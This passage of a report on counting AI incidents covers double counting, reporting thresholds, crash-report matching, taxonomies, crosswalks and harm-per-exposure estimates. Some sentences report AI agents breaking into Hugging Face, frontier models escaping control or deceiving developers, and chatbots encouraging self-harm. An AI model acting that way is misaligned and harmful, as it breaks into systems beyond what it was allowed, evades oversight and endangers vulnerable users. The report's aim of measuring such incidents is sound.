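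This saves companies work but makes the Article 73 total harder to interpret. If a medical AI system injures a patient without violating fundamental-rights law, the case belongs in the medical-device statistics, not the AI Act's. Adding the two sets would count some cases twice, because one event can be both an injury and a rights violation. Using only the AI Act's figures would miss injuries from some of the highest-risk systems.

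In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, through which companies could meet several of these duties at once. It would cover notifications under the GDPR, DORA, NIS2 and other laws, but the proposal did not list serious incidents under the AI Act. A single form would save companies time, but one attack could still appear in three totals if ENISA forwarded the submission to three authorities and each recorded it separately.

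The same package would raise the GDPR's threshold so that companies would have to notify data-protection authorities only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people. They would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Suppose 1,000 breaches a year pose some risk and 300 of them pose a high risk (invented numbers). Notifications would fall by 70 per cent in the first full year, even if security did not improve.

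### How US regulators match reports of one crash

In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems. It has dealt with duplicate reports since then, because the company that developed a robotaxi's software and the company that operates it may both have to report the same crash. Either may also send an update later, for example when it learns that a passenger went to hospital.

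NHTSA publishes these reports in data files that include the different versions. Each report has an identifier and a version number, and a field called "Same Incident ID" links reports from different companies about one crash. To count crashes, analysts have to keep only the latest version of each report and then combine those with the same incident ID.

A hypothetical example shows why both steps matter. Suppose 10 of 100 crashes caused injuries. Two companies reported each injury crash, and both later updated their reports. Two companies also reported each of 20 crashes without injuries, one company reported each of the other 70, and nobody updated those reports.

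| What the analyst counts | Total | With injuries | Share with injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every row in the file | 150 | 40 | 27% |
| The latest version of each report | 130 | 20 | 15% |
| Distinct crashes | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The duplicates inflate the crash total by half and nearly triple the apparent share of crashes with injuries. Serious crashes probably attract more reports and updates, since more companies investigate them and more facts emerge later. Removing a random third of the rows would therefore correct the total but not the injury share.

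Matching the reports doesn't correct for crashes that companies never hear about. In the first driver-assistance data that NHTSA released, covering about ten months to May 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes, partly because its cars can automatically send the company data about a crash, while other manufacturers may depend on customer complaints. The data also didn't include the miles driven with each system, so it couldn't be used to compare their safety.

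NHTSA has changed its threshold too. A 2025 amendment removed the duty to report driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing. A comparison of driver-assistance crashes before and after the amendment would have to leave out the earlier tow-only cases, which is possible because NHTSA's reports record towing separately from injuries and airbag deployment. California's anonymised summaries of AI incidents may not contain enough detail for a similar correction if the state lowers its threshold.

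## What evidence shows that categories steer attention, money and rules?

Most of the evidence that AI incident categories affect attention, money and rules is documentary. It shows that someone quoted a count or adopted a category, though they might have acted the same way without it. Correlational evidence shows only that people's behavior changed along with a category or count, while causal evidence would show that it changed because of the category or count. For example, when a regulator stops collecting reports of one kind of crash, its statistics change, but this doesn't establish that people then worry less about those crashes, spend less on preventing them or write weaker laws.

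### Attention: what happens to the caveats

The AI Index is an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its chapter *Responsible AI* (2026) lists 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024. According to the main text, the database favours English-language media and high-visibility incidents, and a footnote says that totals for past years keep changing. The highlights at the front of the chapter give both totals without these caveats, and Stanford HAI's web summary repeats the highlight.

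Other publications explain the same rise differently. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* treats it as a sign that more people are using AI, while TIME reports that it partly reflects increased media coverage. Both explanations are plausible, and the totals alone can't be used to tell them apart. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republished the previous edition's series, kept the warnings about underreporting and revised totals. In these few examples, the notes to a dataset kept the caveats better than a list of highlights did.

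The AI Index chapter also uses the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), which had a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, and concludes that both databases show a sharp increase. The monitor's front page also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the chapter's account of the monitor leaves this out. Incidents can rise while their share falls. For example, if the number of AI stories doubled while the number of incidents rose by half, the share would fall by a quarter.

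In the chapter's own survey of businesses, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. This doesn't contradict the database, because many of its incidents are scams against individuals that no surveyed company would report, and companies that did have incidents tended to have more of them. But a journalist using the survey could have reported a flat trend in the same year that others reported a 55 per cent rise.

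More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations back it. Its section on fraud, blackmail and sexual deepfakes charts monthly AIM events involving "content generation". The section also includes the caveats that victims are often too embarrassed to report fraud and that most evidence comes from incident databases instead of systematic measurement.

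The category is a poorer fit because "content generation" describes what an AI system does, not the harm that results. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used it as one of two filters to find cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm. The line on the chart can therefore rise because of cases unrelated to deepfakes or fraud.

Besides that chart, the report supports its concern about deepfakes with a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent said that someone had created intimate images of them without consent. That is about 350 people, almost as many as the number of incidents of every kind in the AI Incident Database for 2025. Experts could reasonably have given deepfakes the same attention if neither database existed.

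Incident statistics also inform official advice on priorities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, combines them with safety tests and expert assessments. It names crime and misuse, information integrity and critical systems as the most pressing areas, and recommends promptly containing harms that occur frequently. A government that followed this advice would need to know which harms are frequent, so a change in labelling could alter its priorities. But the ranking doesn't show how much the incident counts contributed, because it combines all three kinds of evidence.

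### How risk professionals follow incidents

People who work on AI risk don't necessarily get their information from databases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports consultations between January and April 2026 with 42 professionals from banks, consultancies, government, universities and campaign groups, 31 by video and 11 in writing. They described relying on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. In financial services, compliance teams passed news links around informally. The participants' most common request was for more incident data that they could filter and sort themselves.

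The influence of categories is difficult to separate from that of the news. A compliance officer who worries about deepfake scams may have seen a chart with a large fraud category, or may only have read the news stories that editors used to compile it.

The team also surveyed 44 professionals, 29 of whom had taken part in the consultation. Forty said they needed better methods for estimating how types of incident change over time, and 42 said they would use a dashboard of results if they could trust it. Trust would require clear inclusion rules, a reproducible method, consistency over time and openness about reporting bias. The respondents had agreed to discuss a project on incident monitoring, so demand is probably weaker among risk professionals in general.

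One of the survey's conclusions doesn't match its published table. The team writes that respondents found it particularly hard to know which risks were increasing, but on the printed scale, where 1 means "very hard" and 5 means "very easy", 23 people chose 4 or 5 and only 13 chose 1 or 2. The scale may be printed backwards. As published, the survey shows that people want better trend data, but not that most of them struggle without it.

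Incident trends seemed to matter little to some of the professionals consulted. People who model technical threats or test AI systems set priorities by what new models can do and when companies will release them. Others follow existing frameworks and controls closely enough that tracking incidents is secondary. Changing an incident category would probably have little effect on either group's work.

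### Money: budgets, investors and patching

Participants from financial services said that trend data for their sector, where it exists, strengthens the case for security reviews and governance spending, and can inform insurance underwriting. This testimony is useful, but it doesn't include an example of a budget or premium that changed after a category grew.

Company filings allow a more demanding test because they show what companies told investors before and after an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues identified 1,049 incidents whose risk type the company hadn't previously disclosed. After 99 of these (9 per cent), the company disclosed the risk type in its next annual or quarterly filing, or reported the incident itself. Only 1 per cent of all the incidents they matched to filings led to a revision that mentioned details of the incident.

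Even the 9 per cent may exaggerate the effect of incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues report that the share of S&P 500 companies telling shareholders that AI was a material risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. The companies behind some of those 99 incidents would therefore probably have added the risk type anyway. The evidence is only a weak correlation, and a comparison with similar companies that had no incident would help to separate the effect of incidents from the general rise in disclosure.

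The legal test for disclosure seems to affect what companies report more than incident labels do. Companies have to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so harm to outsiders counts only if it could cost the company money. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of social system harms. Better labels in the incident databases would not close this gap, because it follows from what investors are entitled to know.

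Investors respond to some information about AI risks. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Investors may have already allowed for the risk, but companies that disclose more may also differ in other ways. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a study which found that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in financial filings. This is closer to causal evidence, but it is about the effect of making records more visible, not of dividing accidents into different categories.

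In cybersecurity, listing a flaw can oblige organizations to spend staff time fixing it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, and in 2021 it ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines. If listed flaws are patched faster than unlisted ones, that alone wouldn't show that listing is the cause, because CISA lists flaws that attackers are already using, and administrators have good reason to fix those first. A stronger study would track the same flaws before and after listing, and compare agencies that must obey the order with companies that don't have to. Even then, the deadline might explain the effect rather than the label "known exploited".

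The catalogue accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. Anthropic, Google and GitHub assigned no CVE to some prompt injections in coding tools, so the catalogue couldn't list them even if attackers began to use them. A decision about what counts as a vulnerability could therefore affect which repairs an agency must make, but this example doesn't show how often that happens.

General security lists have also become part of audits. Version 3.2.1 of PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, named OWASP's guidance and the CWE Top 25 as examples of good practice for developers. Companies that handle card payments have to comply with the standard, so they had a commercial reason to attend to those lists. This documentary evidence concerns lists for ordinary software and doesn't show that OWASP's AI lists have the same influence.

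Bug bounties link categories to payments most directly, since Microsoft sets different maximum awards for prompt injection and command injection. But these awards go to individual researchers and are small compared with a company's security budget. None of this evidence shows that a research grant, a government programme or an insurance price resulted from a change in an AI incident category.

### Rules: which came first?

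When a law and an incident database use similar categories, either could have borrowed from the other, and the dates help show which did. The EU AI Act's list of serious harms resembles the OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident, but the policy concern came before that definition. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act already required companies to report much the same harms.

The law has also influenced the databases. The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts incidents by the AI Act's risk classes, including incidents from years before the Act existed. If a quarter of the incidents fall into the "high risk" class, that is not independent evidence that lawmakers set the right boundaries for that class, because the categories come from the Act itself.

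The share of incidents in each category doesn't easily explain what California's reporting law covers. The largest domain in the MIT data is "malicious actors", and the vast majority of its incidents are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The law instead concentrates on catastrophes and on frontier models that escape control or deceive their developers. Legislators may have left out fraud because other laws already prohibit it.

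Individual incidents may influence governments more than incident totals do. The US government set up its Super Intelligence Force after a run of incidents, and federal agencies defined "SI control incident" in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This timing suggests that a few alarming cases led the agencies to create the category, though they might have acted without those cases.

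Once a definition exists, other organisations can spread it. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident with much the same list of harms as the OECD. The businesses in the AI Index survey also used the OECD's definition when they rated their responses to incidents. The choice of definition can therefore affect later statistics even if it had little influence on the original laws.

Standards may be the easiest way for incident categories to influence companies. In the AI Index survey, 60 per cent of organisations said the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, influenced their responsible-AI practices in 2025. Thirty-six per cent named ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, and 33 per cent named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Consultants in the 2026 consultation wanted incident trends linked to such frameworks to make it clearer how companies should respond. An EU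 policy adviser said a central source of trends would support updates to the code of practice for general-purpose models. These proposals don't show that a trend has already changed a rule.

US guidance on cybersecurity disclosure seems to have directed companies' attention to cyber risk as a category, but it also made their warnings less informative. Research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues had found that companies' warnings about cyber risk were associated with later breaches. After the US securities regulator issued the guidance in 2011, companies began to include such warnings regardless of their exposure, and the association weakened.

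### Do experts worry about what the databases count?

If a risk type's share of incidents steered expert opinion, experts would presumably be most concerned about the most common types. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess the 24 risk types in the MIT taxonomy, which the MIT tracker also uses to classify incidents. They ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025. Between rounds, participants saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own.

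The experts estimated how severe each risk in their own field would be over the next five years if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial loss. Every expert, whatever their field, also chose the three risks that concerned them most. The table lists the five risks rated most severe and the five chosen by the most experts. A dash means a risk was outside the top five on that measure.

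| Risk | MIT domain | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Experts choosing it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | Socioeconomic and environmental | 3.49 | 16.6% | – |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Malicious actors | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | Socioeconomic and environmental | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
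| False information | Misinformation | 3.44 | 12.8% | – |
| Disinformation and influence | Malicious actors | – | – | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | Misinformation | – | – | 21.6% |

Fraud isn't in the top five on either measure, although it dominates the largest domain of recorded incidents. Two of the five most severe risks belong to the socioeconomic and environmental domain, which had under 2 per cent of the MIT tracker's incidents in June 2026 (24 of 1,498). This is evidence against the strong claim that incident categories determine what experts worry about.

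How large the gap between incidents and experts' concerns looks depends on the categories. Grouping both into seven domains makes them seem to agree, because "malicious actors" has the most incidents and also includes weapons and cyberattacks, the experts' most common concern. With 24 risk types, the incidents are mostly scams, but the experts' main concern is weapons.

Splitting a category may also have affected the experts' ranking. Disinformation and the loss of consensus reality (a shared sense of what is true) are closely related. If the study had combined them, between 22.1 and 43.7 per cent of experts would have chosen the combined category, depending on how many chose both. That could have put it ahead of weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 per cent. But weapons and dangerous capabilities overlap too, and combining those would have given between 26.8 and 48.4 per cent. Saeri and colleagues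 acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could plausibly belong in both categories, and that their taxonomy "forced distinct labels". Their data are public, so someone could count the experts who chose at least one category in each pair.

Labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain the difference in incident counts. An analyst would have to move about 272 of the 567 "malicious actors" incidents, or nearly half, to the socioeconomic and environmental domain to make the two counts equal. Allowing several labels per incident might add socioeconomic cases, but many of the scams would need a second label to close the gap.

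Missing reports could explain the difference more easily. An incident has to pass six stages, from detection to a database's scope rules, before it becomes a record. Suppose equal numbers of incidents occurred in the two domains, and those involving malicious actors had a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage. A 53 per cent chance at each stage for socioeconomic harm would then produce the gap of 567 to 24. These rates are hypothetical, but 53 per cent seems plausible for harm that develops slowly and has no obvious victim to contact a journalist.

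Some risks are also hard to record as events. "Competitive dynamics", for example, is the risk that companies or states racing to develop AI will release unsafe systems. If such a system injured someone, an editor would probably label the incident by the injury or the system's failure, because the race was only a background cause. If each incident can have only one label, competitive dynamics could contribute to many incidents while almost none are recorded under it.

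Media interest could affect both sides of the comparison, since experts read the same news. The OECD's analysis of 14 themes found that some take up a growing share of incident coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among experts' concerns but only 20th for severity, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have seemed more salient. If so, the news may have influenced experts' concerns more than their severity ratings.

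The experts may also have overestimated the risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The categories in their severity scale also affected the ratings for AI welfare. The scale included no harm to AI systems themselves, so the experts struggled to rate those risks, and the researchers warn against treating the low ratings as a judgement that the subject is unimportant.

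A reasonable concern with future harm probably explains more of the gap than any of these problems. The experts estimated what might happen by 2030, including disasters with no precedent, while the databases mostly record smaller harms that have already happened. Even a complete, perfectly labelled database would contain few catastrophes in 2026. This is the most likely explanation for the gaps in dangerous capabilities and weapons. For power centralisation, missing reports may matter as much, because some of that harm could already be happening without producing an event that anyone would report. The effect of categories is clearest among the overlapping information risks, where combining two of them could change the order.

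## Which repairs would make AI incident counts more reliable?

If combining two overlapping categories can reorder a list of risks, an obvious repair is to agree on one set of categories that don't overlap. The people who run and study incident databases disagree about whether to attempt this.

### One taxonomy or several?

Agarwal and Nene argue for a single standard, saying that incompatible fields and categories stop analysts from combining databases and that a shared structure would let one sector or region learn from failures in another. If the categories were also mutually exclusive, two countries could add their totals, and the category counts would sum to the number of incidents. But Agarwal and Nene's proposed taxonomy covers only critical digital infrastructure, such as telecoms and power networks, because they think a general-purpose one could miss details that matter there. If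 hospitals and courts made the same argument for their own taxonomies, there would again be several.

When the AI Incident Database (AIID) added its first taxonomy in 2021, McGregor, one of its founders, wrote on its blog that the database "does not offer one canonical source of truth" and would therefore support several taxonomies. In May 2026, McGregor also favoured having many organisations run incident databases for different purposes and share the data.

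One category may not be enough to describe an incident like the mistranslated Facebook greeting. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know what was wrong with the training data, and a civil-rights lawyer needs to know that police arrested someone.

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets conditions for new taxonomies. They shouldn't substantially duplicate existing ones, their definitions should be clear enough to settle classification disputes, and each category needs a unique identifier. Ideally, the categories should also map to those of other major taxonomies. These conditions are sensible, but a taxonomy can meet all of them without stating how many labels an incident may have. One group could assign a single category per incident while another assigns every category that fits, and readers might compare their totals. Requiring each group to publish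 its labelling rule would take almost no effort.

Sidhu and colleagues want governments to reconcile their definitions of an incident, which determine who has to report what, but see no need to do the same for taxonomies.

This seems right, except that some laws also attach duties to categories. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, for example, the reporting deadline depends on the type of harm. Such categories need reconciling as much as definitions do.

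Separate schemes also need a rule for incidents that fit more than one of them. At a workshop in May 2026, NIST planned one set of guidance for attacks on AI and another for misuse and malfunction. McGregor pointed out there that misuse becomes a security incident if a company's hosted model wasn't supposed to fulfil the request. A successful jailbreak could therefore fall under both, and adding the two incident totals would count it twice.

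### Separate fields for cause, method, harm and severity

A database can record causes and consequences in separate fields to avoid ranking them against each other. For EchoLeak, prompt injection would go under method and disclosure of data under harm. In the invented set of 100 incidents, 60 would list injection as a method and 75 would list disclosure as a harm, whichever team labelled them.

The harm field should also separate harm that occurred from harm that could have occurred. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* recommends this so that researchers can track realised harm and still study potential harm. A database could then include EchoLeak without adding to its count of realised harm.

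Agarwal and Nene proposed a schema with 30 fields, four of which hold private details about the submission. They compared the other 26 with the basic records of the AIID and AIAAIC. The AIID had seven and AIAAIC had 18, but only five were in both. Six were in neither, including severity, cause and software version. The comparison leaves out the taxonomies that the AIID hosts, which cover causes and harms for some incidents.

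Separate fields don't prevent overlap within a field. In Agarwal and Nene's infrastructure taxonomy, the examples of "physical harm" include damage to infrastructure and those of "property harm" include damage to power substations, so a burnt-out substation fits both. The taxonomy's severity levels depend mainly on how far an outage spreads, so a regional power cut would seem to count as "moderate" even if it killed a hospital patient.

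The main difficulty in recording an incident's cause is finding it out, since news reports often omit it. The cause field will therefore often contain "unknown". Analysts should publish the number of incidents with unknown causes, because percentages based only on known causes will overrepresent failures that are easy to investigate.

### Several labels, one of them primary

An incident can still have two causes or three kinds of harm, so labellers could record all of them and mark one as primary. The primary labels would add up to the number of incidents, while the full set would show how often each problem occurs. "Prompt injection: 60 incidents, primary in 10" is much harder to misread than "prompt injection: 10". Fractional counting, which divides each incident among its labels, also keeps the total equal to the number of incidents, but few readers would know how to interpret a count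 of 31.7.

The primary label needs a published order of priority, because otherwise two teams could still choose different primary labels for the same incidents. Releasing every record with all its labels is safer, since readers can then apply whichever rule suits their question. A short table of combinations is enough for three categories, but 24 categories have more than 16 million possible combinations, so readers would need a downloadable file.

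Sidhu and colleagues' proposed report form would partly solve the problem of overlapping categories. The person reporting can mark an AI system as the main contributor to an incident, but is asked to select every type of harm that applies and not to say which was most important. If each report named one main system, counts by system would add up to the number of incidents, but counts by harm wouldn't.

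### One identifier for one event

Allmendinger and colleagues had to compare wording and dates to find incidents that appeared in several databases. A shared identifier, like the one in US crash data that links companies' reports of the same crash, would make most of that work unnecessary. McGregor's slides list about seven organisations that track AI or algorithmic incidents. Finding every overlap between seven collections takes 21 pairwise comparisons, but linking them all to a shared register would take only seven sets of links.

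Identifiers can also link successive reports that a company sends to the same authority. Under Sidhu and colleagues' proposal, the authority gives the first report an ID, and the company cites it in every update. In the hypothetical attack on a European bank, this would group ten reports into four series, one for each law. Combining the four series into one would require the authorities to share an identifier.

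Even with shared identifiers, someone would have to decide what counts as one event. The Dutch benefits scandal could have one identifier, with a linked identifier for each family, so that analysts could count at either level. Public identifiers could also compromise confidentiality. If California published an anonymised report under the same identifier as a news story, readers would know which company had filed the report. Authorities could avoid this by matching reports privately and publishing only the corrected total.

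Mistakes in a shared register also spread to every database that uses its identifiers. If the register's editors wrongly merged two incidents, each of those databases would count one too few.

### A common reporting form

Sidhu and colleagues compared the European Commission's draft forms with proposals from the OECD and CSET.

| Subject | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Product identifiers and software versions | How people were using it, its autonomy and its links to other systems | Detailed technical documents |
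| Cause | Open questions at first, with the root cause in the final report | Categories from the start, such as misuse and human error | Categories from the start |
| Impact | Mainly harm to users | Harm to a wider range of groups, such as children and businesses | Also how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can put it right |

Such differences can change a count. If a robotaxi with no passengers hits a pedestrian, a form that covers only users would record no injuries. Sidhu and colleagues' form has separate fields for the numbers of users and non-users. It also lets people mark a number as known, estimated or unknown, so that an analyst doesn't mistake a missing figure for zero.

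An incident's "end date" is also ambiguous. It could be when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped, and after a wrongful arrest these could be years apart. The proposed form uses the date the system returned to normal. That makes the field consistent, but it would be a misleading measure of how long people suffered.

The form's list of harms also has no box for disruption of critical infrastructure, which is in both the EU and OECD definitions. Companies would have to tick "other", and authorities would have to read the descriptions to sort the reports into legal categories.

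A longer form takes more work to complete and review, and companies may be reluctant to fill it in candidly. McGregor notes that safety data is also used in product-liability claims, which makes accident records politically difficult to collect. A common form also doesn't change reporting thresholds. Even if OpenAI had completed one perfectly after the Hugging Face breach, California would have had no legal reason to count the case.

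### Freezing the categories and relabelling old records

A database should number each version of its categories and leave that version unchanged. The AI Incident Database (AIID) keeps the first and second editions of CSET's taxonomy separate, which makes them harder to confuse. OWASP gave the identifier "LLM06" a new meaning in 2026, and when MITRE split a category, it kept the old identifier for only part of it. The AIID's policy is that category identifiers should be unique. The policy should also forbid reusing retired identifiers.

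A fixed list of categories becomes less useful as technology changes, because more cases end up under "other". Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to choose categories that last without constant revision. When a new version is needed, the old records should be relabeled so that the whole series follows the same rules.

Relabeling 1,600 incidents by hand would take 533 hours if two people each spent ten minutes on every incident. CSET discontinued its annotation after nearly 300 incidents, although the AIID's policy prefers taxonomies whose owners keep applying them. A language model can relabel everything quickly, but a change of model may alter the labels as much as the new categories do. To separate the two effects, the analyst would need to run the same model with both versions of the taxonomy.

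An option that takes less work is to label a random sample of records under both versions, much as the FBI recounted crimes under its old rule. A sample of 400 would estimate the share of records that changed category to within about 5 percentage points. That would reveal a large break in a series but not a small one, especially in a rare category. Some old records will also lack the evidence needed to relabel them. For example, a 2019 news story about a financial loss may have no information on whether the victim suffered psychological harm.

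### Can a crosswalk carry totals from one list to another?

A crosswalk links the categories of one taxonomy to those of another, so people can keep using their existing lists. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released in September 2026, links 51 entries from four lists to 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS and the EU AI Act. It is meant to help companies find the controls that address a risk and spot gaps in their defences. Having many links per entry is useful for this, because a company wants to know about every control that might help.

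The same links cause double counting when an analyst uses them to convert incident totals. In this invented example, 100 incidents each have one label from the old list, 60 for injection and 40 for disclosure. The crosswalk links injection to "hijacked instructions" and "misused tools", and disclosure to "misused tools" and "exposed data". The last column shows the result if someone rereads all 100 records and gives each a single new label.

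| New category | Old totals carried across in full | Old totals split equally between links | Records relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked instructions | 60 | 30 | 55 |
| Misused tools | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Exposed data | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Carrying the totals across in full doubles the number of incidents from 100 to 200. Splitting the totals restores the count to 100 but still ranks "misused tools" first, when it should be last. If the analyst converted the inflated totals back to the old list using the same links, the count would rise to 300.

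The crosswalk would be safer to use for statistics if each link showed whether the two categories were equivalent, one contained the other, or they partly overlapped. Analysts could convert equivalent categories automatically. They could also move a narrower category into a broader one, as long as they counted each record only once. For any other conversion, someone would have to check the individual records.

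Keeping a crosswalk current is a large job. An earlier version from OWASP's GenAI Data Security Initiative covered 41 entries and 21 frameworks, which makes 861 possible pairs. The September version has 1,275, almost 50% more, and every revised list means more pairs to check. OWASP's 2026 list for language models also includes its own links to other frameworks (OWASP, 2026), so the two sets of links have to stay consistent.

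Language models could do some of this work, but they sometimes assign categories that don't exist. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that human reviewers can miss these in spot-checks, though simple automatic rules catch them easily. Such rules can't catch a real category applied wrongly, as in the probable typing error that put an ordinary installer flaw under prompt injection. To catch those errors, the Alliance suggests comparing the model's choices with links derived by a different method.

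### Measuring harm against exposure

Even perfect labels wouldn't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because the number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded harm = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harm that gets recorded

If twice as many people use a chatbot, the number of reported incidents can double even if each conversation is as safe as before. It can also double because journalists take more interest in such incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tries to separate these effects by starting with a precise question instead of a category. The question has four parts, and the example below is about chatbots and self-harm.

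| Part of the question | In the self-harm case |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | A calendar year |

Analysts can use the same records to answer different questions, but each analyst has to state what they are counting. A narrow question, such as how many teenagers died by suicide after using a chatbot, leaves out adults and people who survived an attempt. When these partial matches greatly outnumber the full ones, the analyst should consider widening the question.

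The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements, such as official crash reports, are best. If there are none, the analyst can combine partial sources, using incident databases to set a minimum for harm. If that isn't possible either, the analyst can ask experts for a plausible range. If the range covers more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst should give no estimate.

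The two trends lead to one of four results, each with a suggested response.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue the current approach |

The fifth result, "unclassifiable", covers cases where the evidence is too weak or a trend is too close to flat. This category is useful because readers might otherwise take a lack of matching records in a database as evidence of no harm.

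### The chatbot self-harm case

The framework's researchers estimated that weekly US chatbot users grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that rate to every chatbot in both years. They used OpenAI's tests to estimate the share of unsuitable answers at 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

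| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with an unsuitable answer (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |

The result is "mitigating". Someone who looked only at the AIID would think the problem had grown sixfold, but these estimates suggest that the average conversation became safer while total harm rose. "Mitigating" therefore doesn't mean the problem is small or shrinking.

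The numbers in the table are rough. OpenAI measured its answers on deliberately challenging conversations, so applying those rates to all conversations probably overstates the harm in both years. The trend still holds if the overstatement was about the same in both years. A more serious problem is that no one knows whether other companies' chatbots improved as ChatGPT did, and ChatGPT's share of use was falling.

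Annual totals also obscure a fall in unsuitable answers during 2025. The estimated number of users roughly tripled that year, but the share of answers that were unsuitable fell from 60 to 8 per cent. On those figures, the monthly number of unsuitable answers more than halved between January and December, even though the year's total was higher than in 2024. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period. Quarterly estimates would have supported a more hopeful conclusion.

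To allow for uncertainty, the researchers simulated many possible values for harm and exposure. They gave "mitigating" a weight of 59 per cent, "unclassifiable" 32 per cent and "escalating" 10 per cent. Calculated from their inputs, the probability that harm per exposure fell is about 82 per cent and the probability that it rose is 14 per cent, with little change in the remaining cases. The weight for "mitigating" is lower than 82 per cent because the method subtracts the probability of a rise from the probability of a fall and treats only the difference as classifiable.

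The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but here the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of unsuitable answers. If they overcounted users in one year, both estimates would be too high and harm per exposure would stay the same. The weight for "mitigating" may therefore be too low.

### Which questions have no answer yet?

Autonomous vehicles gave the clearest result of the researchers' five cases. Crash reports to the US regulator rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5, and "mitigating" received a weight of 91 per cent. The 2025 mileage estimate depends on Waymo's share of the industry, which the researchers took as the average of two figures, 49 and 68 per cent. With either figure alone, the rate still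 falls, to 4.4 or 7.5. The crash data can include several reports of one crash, so the fall in the rate is more certain than the rates themselves.

The other three cases were unclassifiable:

- **AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.** Recorded breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50, but breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of the firm was unknown in about 70 per cent of the sector's breaches, and no source separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't.
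- **Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors.** The AIID had six matching records for 2022 and six for 2024, covering 6 people in the first year and somewhere between 15 and 71 in the second. There is no national record of how many searches state and local police run.
- **Investment scams with deepfakes.** Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 to 73,000 in a year. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but 2025 was the first year for which the FBI's report had a section on AI. Most victims never complain, and nobody counts the people who saw a fake video and ignored it.

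Answering one question takes an hour or two, so an annual check on all 24 MIT risk types might take 24 to 48 hours. Missing data is a bigger limit, especially for deliberate harm, because attackers don't report their failed attempts. "Malicious actors" is also the largest domain in the MIT tracker, so this method currently works worst for the kind of incident that the databases record most. Governments could fill some of the gaps, for example by requiring police forces to publish how many facial-recognition searches they run each year. That would supply the missing exposure figure for wrongful arrests, but a similar rule wouldn't work on scammers.
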